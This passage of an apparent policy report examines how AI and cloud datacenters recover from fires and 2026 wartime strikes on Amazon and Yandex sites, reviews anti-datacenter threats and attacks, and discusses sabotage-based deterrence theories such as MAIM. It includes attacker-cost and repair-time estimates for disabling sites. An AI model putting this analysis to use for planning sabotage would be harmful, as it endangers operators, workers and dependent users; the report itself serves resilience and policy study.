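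That forecast was too optimistic. On 17 October, 357 of the 709 systems were working, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*. After five weeks, 631 were back, including all 40 with the highest priority, The Asia Business Daily reported. By 14 November, staff had restored every system that was to stay in Daejeon, but 13 others were still waiting to restart at a centre in Daegu, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*. The last of those returned on 29 December, and the ministry announced full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire.

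If the infrastructure was working after two days, most of the 95 days can't have been spent waiting for transformers or chillers. Staff had to check systems, replace computers and move some services to another city. Some data was never recovered, and the Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that a storage service where officials kept their work had no backup. The National Assembly has since approved money to improve disaster recovery and gradually relocate the ageing centre.

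A frontier AI site would have some advantages in the same position. Its accelerators mostly do one kind of work, so engineers wouldn't have to restore hundreds of different government systems. A developer with copies of its weights and checkpoints elsewhere also wouldn't lose its model. But damaged accelerators could take much longer to replace than ordinary servers.

### Failures that lasted hours

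Most datacenter failures are much shorter than the famous disasters at Strasbourg and Daejeon. In late 2025, a maintenance mistake caused a chiller failure at a datacenter run by CyrusOne. The failure stopped trading at CME, the American derivatives exchange, and affected markets around the world, but the outage lasted only 11 hours, according to Donnellan and colleagues. The recovery can't have depended on a newly ordered chiller, which would have taken months to arrive.

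They also found that 55 percent of the outages they tracked from public reports in 2025 ended within 12 hours. This is at best a rough guide to repair times, because the 122 cases include software errors and cut cables as well as damaged buildings, and depend on what the press and companies choose to report. News coverage favours large public services, so a fire at a site that isn't yet serving anyone may be missing from the data. They themselves rate the accuracy of public reports as poor and use the reports mainly to follow trends.

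Long outages don't always involve broken machinery. The same report describes a ransomware attack that stopped online sales at the British retailer Marks & Spencer for 46 days, an outage that replacing equipment would not have shortened.

### When an outage would last for months

Neither big fire tested the situation the security lead described. OVHcloud had high-voltage equipment in transit within two days, and the Korean ministry reported its infrastructure repaired just as quickly. The accidents therefore neither confirm nor rule out that losing one component can stop a site for six months.

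The estimate of six months or more is based on equipment lead times. Repairs would take that long only if the site lost equipment that it cannot run without and that takes months to order, and the owner had no spare and could not borrow or substitute one. Otherwise, past accidents suggest that most of the site's work would resume within hours or weeks, although cleanup after a major fire can extend the last repairs to three months. A destroyed building is an exception, because spare parts cannot replace it.

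The estimate of six months to a year is reasonable for an owner who has no spare. An owner with a spare in another building and a crew ready to install it should recover from the same loss in about two months, and perhaps much less.

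## Datacenters struck in war in 2026

The fires at Strasbourg and Daejeon were accidents, but in 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine deliberately attacked datacenters. Two of the owners, Amazon and the Russian internet company Yandex, have published enough to trace their recovery. Yandex restored its main services in about three weeks, and most of Amazon's customers moved to other parts of its network. Repairing the buildings has taken much longer, and more than six months after the first strike, Amazon still had no reopening date for the damaged sites.

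### Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, groups its datacenters into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, separate sites meant to keep services running if one fails. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, explained that a region's zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other, and that the sites' guards, fences and cameras are intended to keep out intruders, not missiles.

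The US and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, objects struck a datacenter in the UAE and started a fire, according to an Amazon notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters shut off the building's power and generators, as firefighters had at Strasbourg.

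Amazon gave a fuller account a day later, in a notice that Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces. Drones had hit two of its facilities in the UAE directly, and another drone had come down near a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power, and in some cases water from firefighting did further damage. Two of the three UAE zones had serious problems. The third was running normally, except for some services that depended on the other two.

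Amazon had not designed the region to withstand the loss of two zones at once, which TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes as unprecedented. A standard recovery plan assumes a local failure, such as a fire or a power cut, after which the other zones take over. Many of Amazon's services depend on its main storage service, so engineers began changing the software to let that service run on the equipment that still worked. They also prioritized the tools customers needed to copy their data out. But Amazon warned that some services would have to wait for repairs to the buildings.

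The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) reports two disruptions in Bahrain in March and a hit on another zone in April. The April disruption took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility*, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for an attack on an AWS building in Bahrain, so at least one of the hits was probably intentional.

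Amazon had been advising customers to leave the region since the first Bahrain zone was damaged, at least four weeks before the region failed. Most did so before the failure, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. If Iran had disabled both zones on the same night, customers without copies of their data elsewhere would have had no time to make them.

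### The Gulf sites six months later

Amazon's forecasts got steadily worse. On 30 April it expected recovery to take several more months and had suspended billing, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Pingoru, an automated cloud outage tracker, had marked the incident as resolved nine days earlier. On 3 September the database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that its customers' systems on rented AWS servers in Bahrain were not running and could not be moved or backed up. Those in the UAE still had significant problems.

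On 15 September, 198 days after the first strike, Amazon announced that it could not restore data and resources customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. The Council on Foreign Relations article understates this by describing it as a loss at two facilities, because the Bahrain loss covers a whole region.

The announcement was about the data, though some headlines implied that Amazon had given up on the sites. In the UAE notice, which StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard* reproduces, Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and still trying to recover what it could in the other two zones. One of those is the zone that was running normally in March, and Amazon didn't explain in the notice what happened to it. Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, at least ten months after the first strike there.

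The Gulf outage of more than six months is a poor measure of how long a damaged datacenter takes to repair, because Amazon was trying to repair these sites during a war. In March it called conditions in the region unpredictable, and a month later Bahrain suffered another strike. An owner might reasonably delay installing expensive equipment until another attack looked less likely, and that point may not have come. In October Iran's security chief warned that datacenters would be targets if the fighting resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Amazon's notices don't separate the time lost to damage, to waiting for deliveries and to the risk of further attacks.

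### Strikes on Ukrainian and Russian datacenters

Russia was attacking Ukrainian datacenters before Ukraine struck Yandex. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* links to the outlet's 28 September report on continuing Russian strikes, which Russia called a "mandatory digital detox". *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv presented its strikes as retaliation. Neither article gives the extent of the damage to the Ukrainian sites or the repair time.

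Ukrainian drones hit Yandex's datacenters in Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Benson dates the first two strikes to 9 October, but that is the day Yandex announced them. The Sasovo and Vladimir datacenters shut down completely, and several modules of the Kaluga datacenter stopped working.

The strikes therefore affected half of Yandex's large datacenters. Meduza counts "six major data centers" in one article and six "known" ones in *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone strikes* (2026). Meduza also mentions that Yandex has had servers in Kazakhstan since 2024, so six is best understood as the number of large sites in Russia.

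Yandex had prepared to lose one of its six datacenters by regularly shutting one down as a drill and shifting the work to the other five, according to BBC News Russian, as cited by Meduza. If the six were the same size, this would work as long as Yandex used no more than five-sixths of its total capacity, or 83 percent. The limit falls to 67 percent with two sites down and 50 percent with three, and few companies want to leave half their servers idle. After the third strike, Yandex Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses, went into emergency mode. A Russian market analyst took this to mean that it had no spare capacity left.

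The outages spread beyond Yandex because many companies relied on its servers. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports problems with payments, taxis, media websites and glucose monitoring for people with diabetes. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026 and that there was disruption in at least six countries.

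Ukraine then struck other companies' datacenters. On 14 October a drone hit a datacenter in Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The site was still under construction, so the strike may not have interrupted any service. On the night of 18 October a drone hit a datacenter of the internet company VK in the Leningrad region, and VK said its services kept running normally. These dates come from Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026), an account of how Yandex recovered.

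### What Yandex recovered and what it lost

Yandex began restoring search, maps, taxis and email within days, but did not restore all its key services until the end of October. On 2 December its engineers said they had restored payments and access to money first, then credit products and transaction histories. For cloud customers, they opened a new availability zone in 13 days, which Yandex said normally takes months.

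On 10 November Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reported that Yandex could not restore the rest because equipment was critically damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

Reports disagree on what the 2.84 percent is a share of. Meduza describes it as a share of all customer data in Yandex Cloud, while The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data that the strikes affected. If the strikes affected half of all customer data, the loss under the second reading would be about 1.4 percent of the total. Under either reading, some customers could have lost all their data. TechRadar's *Yandex users may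 have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* notes that Yandex hasn't disclosed how many customers lost data.

Yandex Disk, a consumer file storage service, lost less data. Yandex keeps copies of each file at different sites, so a file was available as long as one copy was. Engineers spent several weeks rebuilding racks of drives and reassembling damaged files. By 30 November they had restored access to 99.99 percent of the data and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. The same strikes hit both services, so the difference in losses was probably due to where the copies were stored.

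Yandex has since turned backups on by default for new virtual machines (rented servers that exist as software), according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Customers can still switch them off. Industry sources told the Russian business newspaper Kommersant that some companies were already moving their systems out of Russia.

### The three supercomputers

The Yandex sites housed three supercomputers that the company uses to train its AI models, among other things. According to TechRadar, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov are at the Sasovo site and Galushkin is at the Vladimir site, both of which shut down. Early reports did not establish whether the drones had damaged the supercomputers. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicted a setback for Russian AI because their chips would be hard to replace.

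Ten days after that article, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they would go on training language models "once brought back online", so they were still off on 26 October, 18 days after the first strike. Yandex has an interest in sounding reassuring, and there is no independent confirmation of its statement. If it is true, the scarce chips survived and Yandex lost weeks or months of computing.

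The machines are also small by current standards. Their peak speeds add up to about 70 petaflops. (The Insider's lower total, 50.36 petaflops, is probably the speed they reached in benchmark tests.) They use Nvidia A100 chips, each rated at about 19.5 teraflops for the same kind of arithmetic, which implies roughly 3,600 chips. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of well over a million newer and faster chips. A company can truck 3,600 chips to another building with enough power for them, but it couldn't move a gigawatt campus that way.

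### Six months for new equipment

On 12 October Kommersant reported that replacing Yandex's equipment could take up to six months. This is at most weak support for the security lead in the Gladstone report, who guessed that an outage would last at least six months. The Insider and Meduza both give Kommersant's six months as an upper limit, although Meduza's headline changes it to "about six months". The Insider attributes the estimate to one unnamed source in the IT industry, while Meduza attributes it to several.

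The estimate also seems to be mostly about servers. Market participants told Kommersant that large numbers of servers would be nearly impossible to get before the end of 2026, and that Yandex would have to buy through several channels, including foreign ones. The Gladstone claim is about a component of the site's infrastructure that even undamaged servers need to run. If Yandex's servers arrive in six months but its power equipment takes a year, the site will stay shut for a year.

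Yandex itself said in October that it could not yet give a timeline for repairs. Six months from the strikes would be April 2027, so it is too early to tell whether the estimate was right.

### The cases compared

The table shows each datacenter's status at the latest date for which its owner or a news outlet has published details, up to December 2026. The entries for service recovery and lost data at Yandex cover its three sites together.

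| Date (2026) | Site | Damage | Service recovery | Site recovery | Data lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 March | AWS, UAE | Two facilities hit; structural, power and water damage | Most customers moved to other regions | Replacement under way in September; no date | Data held only in one of three zones | Pingoru, StatusGator |
| March and April | AWS, Bahrain | Two zones disrupted; region offline | Most customers left before the April shutdown | Next update in early 2027 | Data held only in the region | Help Net Security, The Times of Israel |
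| By late September | Ukrainian datacenters | No details | No details | No details | No details | Meduza |
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown | Key services by the end of October | No date; equipment may take up to six months | 2.84% of cloud customer data | The Insider, Meduza |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules out | As for Sasovo | As for Sasovo | As for Sasovo | The Insider |
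| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown | As for Sasovo | As for Sasovo | As for Sasovo | Vedomosti |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Drone hit; extent unclear | Site under construction | No details | No details | Vedomosti, Council on Foreign Relations |
| 18 October | VK, Leningrad region | Drone hit; extent unclear | No interruption, according to VK | No details | No details | Vedomosti |

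### The cost of the weapons

A proper comparison of cost and damage would need the number of drones launched and the owner's repair bill. The statements from Amazon and Yandex give neither. Defenders shoot some drones down and others miss, so counting only the hits would understate the cost of the strikes.

We can still estimate how many drones an attacker could waste before spending more than the owner loses. Common estimates of the price of a Shahed-136, Iran's best-known long-range attack drone, run from $20,000 to $50,000. On the same assumptions as before, six idle months at a $2 billion site cost the owner about $200 million, enough to buy 4,000 drones at $50,000 each. An attacker who launched 100 drones for every site put out of action would spend $5 million per site, a fortieth of the owner's loss. With 1,000 drones per site, the attacker would spend $50 million, a quarter of the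 loss.

These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's advantage. They leave out launch crews, failed operations and retaliation, and an ordinary cloud site may be worth much less than $2 billion. For a larger AI site, they may understate the advantage.

A single drone costs about as much as the whole attack in the Gladstone claim, but Harris and Harris had in mind a small operation against one component, cheap enough for a state to deny. The 2026 strikes were open acts of war, and most would-be saboteurs could not copy them because they have no air force.

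### Gulf AI projects and insurance

The strikes have changed how the Gulf plans to build AI datacenters, but they haven't stopped construction. The largest project is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 with American partners including OpenAI and Nvidia. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, cites six people who said the government was quietly revising the plan because of the war. In April Iran's armed forces had named Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, as a possible target.

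The original design covered ten square miles. According to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*, four of the sources expected a network of datacenters across the country instead, and officials were also considering underground construction and air defences. Stargate UAE itself, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, was expected to go ahead, with its first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42 told Reuters that work was on schedule and that it reviews the details continuously.

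Splitting the campus across separate sites would limit what one strike could destroy. But a dispersed network is better suited to serving users than to training models, and it would give a thief more places to try to steal the weights.

Companies are also building datacenters in Saudi Arabia. EnterpriseAM's *Adnoc Gas has a potential new buyer for the extra gas* (2026) reported in November that two companies were constructing the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, and that a third was investing $1.2 billion in expanding its datacenters. This construction doesn't prove that investors consider the danger small, because they committed to some of these projects before the war and half-built sites are expensive to abandon.

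UAE officials have started to describe protection as part of datacenter design. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, called datacenters critical national infrastructure at a conference in Abu Dhabi, according to Gulf News' *Tech leaders call for united approach to power, security, architecture for AI*. He wanted protection to extend to substations, cable routes and suppliers with remote access.

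Insurance for datacenters in the region has become more expensive, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war, so owners have to buy cover against strikes separately, and its price rises with the risk of another attack. I expect this expense to matter more for AI sites than for ordinary ones, because owners have much more money invested in each building.

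Customers also bear part of the risk. On the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to classify attacks with drones, missiles and other weapons as force majeure, events for which it accepts no liability. A business that lost its only copy of a database may have no one to claim compensation from.

### What carries over to American AI sites

The clearest lesson for an American developer is to keep a distant copy of its model weights and training checkpoints. Customers of both companies kept their data if they had a copy far enough away, and some of those who relied on one place lost it for good. The Bahrain case also shows that several zones in one region can fail in the same war. A developer that stored its only copies at two sites in the same area would risk losing both.

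Amazon and Yandex had both planned for the loss of one site or zone, and both had problems when they lost more. An American developer with most of its accelerators at one campus would be worse off after losing just that campus, because its other sites would not have enough spare capacity to take on the work.

The repair times apply less well to American datacenters. In the Gulf, the threat of more strikes gave Amazon reason to delay repairs, and Yandex is buying equipment under sanctions. An American owner in peacetime could send in repair crews as soon as the building was safe and order chips directly from Nvidia. It would still have to wait for transformers and switchgear, and perhaps for chips. A Russian consultant quoted by Meduza blamed Yandex's difficulties partly on a worldwide shortage of computing equipment, especially AI accelerators. I expect an American site with similar damage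 would reopen sooner than the sites in the Gulf or Russia.

Restarting a large training job could be harder, however, because it can't be moved a piece at a time as ordinary cloud work can. A new zone opened in only 13 days, but a zone of ordinary servers would be no use to such a job. Yandex's supercomputers, the closest match to a frontier site, were still offline after 18 days, although the company said they were undamaged.

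The strikes show that states are willing to attack datacenters. Three did so within eight months, all of them already at war. But the strikes provide little evidence about the $20,000 attack, because explosives, fires and water damaged many things at once, so we can't tell whether losing one component would have shut a site down.

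## Who might attack an AI datacenter: plots, threats and strategic theory

No publicly known attack has disabled a frontier AI datacenter in peacetime. The closest US case was an explosion in June 2026 at an Arizona electricity substation that serves datacenters, which did about $148,000 of damage and caused no power cut. The two best-known attacks over AI that year targeted people, not buildings. Governments are better equipped than any of these attackers, and some strategists think governments' ability to wreck each other's AI projects could keep the peace.

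### Lawful opposition

Seven in ten Americans oppose having a datacenter nearby, according to a Gallup poll cited in The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026). The research firm Data Center Watch counted hundreds of local groups in 42 states campaigning against datacenters by the end of 2025, according to *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing from The Soufan Center, which studies political violence.

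These peaceful campaigns have held up far more American datacenter construction than any known saboteur has. The firm also estimates that opponents blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026), a Newsweek article reprinted by the Miami Herald. In Festus, Missouri, voters replaced every council member up for re-election after the council approved a datacenter. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of AI datacenters until new laws on product safety, workers and the environment are in place, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71*.

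Arrests are a poor guide to who is violent, because a tally of datacenter arrests would count different cases the same way. In April 2026, police arrested a 26-year-old man at a meeting in Imperial County, California, about a proposed datacenter. He says an officer removed him after he applauded another speaker, and he denies threatening the board's chair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man speaking against data center arrested at Imperial County board meeting* (2026). Ten days later, deputies in the same county arrested a 22-year-old man over alleged threats of violence on Facebook against a datacenter developer. Prosecutors expected to charge him with a felony, according to KPBS's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* (2026).

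### Threats online and official warnings

The Soufan Center surveyed anti-AI posts and found that the most frequent threat was physical sabotage of planned or working datacenters. Its analysts read some posts themselves and collected others automatically. They describe the number of violent comments as small but growing. They publish no counts, so it is hard to say how fast the number is growing or how many people are writing the comments.

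In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a Philadelphia police office that shares intelligence with other agencies, warned in a bulletin that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI datacenters. According to The Intercept, which obtained the bulletin, the analysts' evidence included a meme, an anonymous blog post that named no target, and references to the science fiction novel *Dune*. The analysts conceded that they had no specific information about plans to attack a datacenter in the area. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the police department had been monitoring social media posts critical of datacenters.

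They also listed calls for boycotts and extensive complaints about utility bills as signs of a rising threat. Much of the public would meet that standard. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, accused the police of hyping a threat that might not exist. A police spokesman replied that such assessments help agencies understand emerging hazards and don't treat lawful speech as criminal.

Other agencies have issued similar warnings. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* summarises documents that WIRED obtained from federal, state and local bodies. An intelligence office in western Pennsylvania warned that states, criminals and extremists "may target" American datacenters, and a New York bureau thought that protests over AI could turn into unrest and extremist violence within five years. None of these warnings includes an estimate of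 how likely an attack is.

### Attacks on people

In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had backed a datacenter in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, prosecutors say, a 20-year-old man threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to The Soufan Center, he had moved from an interest in AI safety to fear of extinction and then to support for martyrdom. He had once joined a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and the group disowned the attack.

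Threats have also driven at least one official out of office. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May 2026 because of death threats connected with a 1.4-gigawatt site for OpenAI's Stargate programme. The township's board had voted against rezoning the land, but construction went ahead after a settlement.

People online mostly threaten buildings, while the known attackers went after individuals. Tighter security may partly explain the difference. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who wrote a 2026 study of AI and political violence for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, told Newsweek that as executives hire guards and companies lock down their offices, violence "displaces toward softer, more accessible targets", such as local officials whose addresses are public. He blames the violence on job losses and governments' failure to keep up with AI, and he thinks the same grievances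 can attract the far left, the far right and environmental extremists.

The theory is plausible, but the April attacks provide little evidence for it. The shots at the councilman's house came before the attack on the executive, and nothing suggests that either attacker first considered a better-guarded target. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, though, securing a datacenter could increase the danger to the people who approved it.

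### Plots and damage

In June 2026 the authorities foiled a plot to attack a UFC fight night at the White House. According to prosecutors cited by the Miami Herald, one suspect had joined an online group whose complaints included government corruption, the handling of the Jeffrey Epstein files and the water that datacenters use. The authorities first charged five people. *Eight indicted over plan to attack White House UFC fight* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that a grand jury indicted eight a month later. The case is evidence that datacenters feature in extremist grievances, but the alleged target was a crowd of spectators, not a datacenter.

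In an older federal case, a Texas man pleaded guilty in 2021 to trying to blow up an Amazon datacenter in Virginia. He hoped to knock out much of the internet, but an undercover FBI employee had supplied him with fake explosives. The plot was unrelated to AI, and it didn't get far enough to show whether it would have shut down the site.

The Arizona case went furthest. The county attorney says that on 21 June 2026 a 23-year-old man broke into a substation in Mesa and caused an explosion and a fire while trying to install an explosive device. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* reports that he suffered severe burns and arrived at hospital in critical condition. He had called the emergency services himself, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). The charges include arson and burglary, and his trial starts in March 2027.

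Prosecutors have yet to prove any of this. Soon after the break-in, a detective said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* that the motive was unknown, and the later reports of the indictment don't give one. Some headlines mention the datacenters, but people attack substations for other reasons too. The damage was to the utility's equipment, and the utility reported no outages. There is no indication that the substation serves a site that trains or runs the most capable models.

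If the allegations are true, an untrained man was able to get in and cause an explosion, but he nearly died and the power stayed on, so a cheap attack isn't necessarily an effective one. This is one reason to doubt Edouard Harris's suggestion that a smart person with some time and money could carry out the attack in the Gladstone report. It is much weaker evidence about what a trained team could do, and Harris and Harris took a trained team to the datacenter they inspected.

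The public record could be missing cases, since companies have little reason to announce a failed attempt. The Harris brothers described one such attempt to TIME, against a component of a large AI datacenter, but neither they nor Perrigo cited a court record of it. A successful attack would be much harder to hide, because users would notice the outage and satellite images might show the damage. An attacker might still be able to pass it off as an ordinary breakdown.

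### What a state might want

A government can pay for trained people, wait for years and try again after a failure. The strikes of 2026 came from governments already at war, but a peacetime attack risks starting a war. States therefore have a reason to prefer sabotage they can deny.

Russia may be preparing covert attacks in the United States. *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in US* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the Justice Department charged Russian operatives in September 2026 with plotting attacks in several places, including the United States. According to the indictment, their network is one arm of the apparatus that Russia uses for attacks abroad. The charges are evidence that Russia is willing to use covert violence, but not that it is interested in AI datacenters.

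One possible motive for attacking an AI datacenter is military. Iran threatened American AI datacenters in the Middle East because AI was used to select targets in Iran, according to a WIRED report summarised by the Center for AI Safety. Another possible motive is the fear that a rival will build superintelligence first, and a theory of deterrence is based on that fear.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

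In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, call their theory mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that nuclear powers would hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return. The argument runs roughly as follows:

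1. A state that builds superintelligence first could gain a decisive advantage over all the others, or could lose control of it. Its rivals have reason to fear both.
2. Rivals can stop the project before it succeeds. They can sabotage it covertly, attack it openly through computer networks or, as a last resort, strike the datacenters.
3. The state knows this, so it expects a bid for superintelligence to end in a wrecked project and perhaps a wider conflict.
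4. It therefore holds back. It can afford to, because it could do the same to a rival that tried.

The fourth step makes the arrangement mutual, because a state that could not stop its rivals would be restraining itself while they went ahead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny advocating attacks on other countries' facilities. They present MAIM as a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, because those powers already have the motives and some of the means, such as cyberattacks. Their recommendations aim to keep that situation stable.

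*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the same idea "threat of sabotage" and suggests it may be the default outcome. It describes a ladder of escalation from cyberattacks and model poisoning (tampering with a model so that it misbehaves) to the destruction of datacenters or chip supply chains. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and later American cyber operations against North Korea's nuclear programme and, jointly with Israel, against Iran's.

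The precedents show that states will sabotage a programme they fear, which is the second step of the argument. They don't show the last step, that the prospect of sabotage persuades anyone to stop, since Iran went on enriching uranium and North Korea built its bomb. None of these cases was mutual in the way that MAIM requires, since Iran, for example, could not have disabled the American nuclear arsenal in return.

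### Whether a vulnerable datacenter is a danger

Harris and Harris see a datacenter that a rival can disable as a national security failure. Under MAIM, the same weakness helps keep the peace, because a state that can't protect its project has less reason to race.

Harris and Harris want to deter saboteurs with the prospect of retaliation if investigators can trace the attack, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the prospect of sabotage to deter whoever is trying to build superintelligence.

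The positions conflict most over defences against the strongest states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better monitoring could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If AI projects also became highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable. On this view, defending a datacenter well might make it more likely to provoke a war.

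Cheap protection is much less controversial. The fix in the Gladstone report might stop a lone extremist, but a major power could pay for a more elaborate attack and so would keep its deterrent. A supporter of MAIM could therefore endorse the fix at every American site without contradicting the theory.

Harris and Harris also want an American superintelligence project to disrupt similar projects abroad. Combined with strong defences, this would let the US sabotage rivals without being sabotaged itself. That would benefit the US, but MAIM predicts that a rival would try to prevent such a one-sided advantage, possibly by attacking before the defences were finished.

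### Seeing a rival's progress

Deterrence by sabotage fails if nobody can tell when to act. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it.

Satellite images show how big a site is but not how far the work inside has progressed. If better techniques keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the same chips can do the work of four times as many after 16 months, with no visible change to the buildings. A rival relying on these images could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

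Spying could provide the visibility that MAIM requires. Harris and Harris think that China may at any given time know more about OpenAI's advances than the US government does, because American agencies don't spy on American companies. If so, China already has much of that visibility, but it doesn't follow that the US can see into Chinese laboratories equally well. Better security at AI companies would reduce visibility, so it could weaken deterrence even if it did nothing to protect buildings.

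### Spreading the work over many sites

A state could reduce the threat by dividing its computing among several sites. Suppose that each attempt at sabotage has a 30 percent chance of disabling a site. A rival could then stop a single-site project with one attempt 30 percent of the time. If the project uses ten equal sites and can continue with half of them, the rival has to disable at least six. Even if it attacks all ten once, its chance of stopping the project is about 5 percent, assuming that the outcomes are independent.

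The ten sites might not be independent, since an attacker could disable them all together if they share a flaw. An attacker could also target the chip supply chain, which is harder to spread out. Splitting a large training run across sites also slows it down. Still, dispersal would push a rival towards larger and more visible operations, which carry the greatest risk of war.

Repairs have a similar effect. An owner with the right spare could restart about two months after losing a major piece of equipment, so a rival would have to strike several times a year to hold the project back. After each attack, the owner would know more about what to guard against.

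### Escalation and the problem of blame

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM can prevent escalation "if carefully maintained". They treat physical attacks as a last resort, which answers the charge that they recommend air strikes on datacenters. But this leaves open what happens if the milder options fail. A government that believes a rival is months from a decisive advantage may not have time to try those first, and the rival can't be sure that an attack on its datacenters isn't the start of a larger war.

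Blame is also hard to assign, because breakdowns are common and even a thorough investigation may not find the cause. French investigators never established the root cause of the 2021 fire in Strasbourg, although they had access to the site and no enemy was trying to mislead them. In a tense period, a government might mistake a battery fire for sabotage and retaliate against a country that had done nothing. It might also retaliate against a rival state for a lone extremist's attack, particularly if its officials believed that rivals worked through proxies.

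An owner who mistakes covert sabotage for an accident will repair the site and carry on, because nobody has delivered a threat. Sabotage deters the owner only if they suspect that the damage was deliberate and that more will follow. A saboteur therefore has to choose between staying hidden and delivering a threat.

A defender of MAIM can fairly reply that deterrence doesn't depend on proof, because a government deciding whether to start a project only has to believe that some rival would sabotage it, without knowing which. But after an attack, the victim has to decide whom to punish, and the wrong choice could start a war. The Russian indictment is some evidence that investigators can trace a covert network to a government, but a criminal case may take far longer than a government in a crisis will wait.

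### Stealing a model and then sabotaging its maker

Sabotage could also help a country win the race to superintelligence. In a footnote, Harris and Harris describe a scenario they attribute to national security professionals, many with experience in intelligence. China sees that an American company is close to superintelligence and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. It would then sabotage the company's further development in a way it could disguise or deny, and give the stolen technology to its own leading companies to finish.

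The professionals called this "a very real possibility" under the conditions of early 2025. Later in the footnote, the brothers go further and say that American companies racing for superintelligence are more likely than not to lose this way at the last minute, but they give no additional evidence for this.

China could turn a deficit in AI into a lead by stealing an American company's model and then sabotaging the company's datacenter. Theft alone would leave the company with everything it had, so it would stay ahead unless China could finish developing the model first. Sabotage alone would delay one company but wouldn't give China a model.

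Suppose that the American company needs three more months when the theft occurs, and that the Chinese companies need nine months with the stolen material. For the Chinese companies to finish first, sabotage would have to delay the American company by more than six months. An eight-week repair would be too short, but a 49-week outage, the earlier estimate for an owner without a spare, would be long enough only if the company could not move the work to another site. Other American developers might also be close behind, and China would have to stop them as well.

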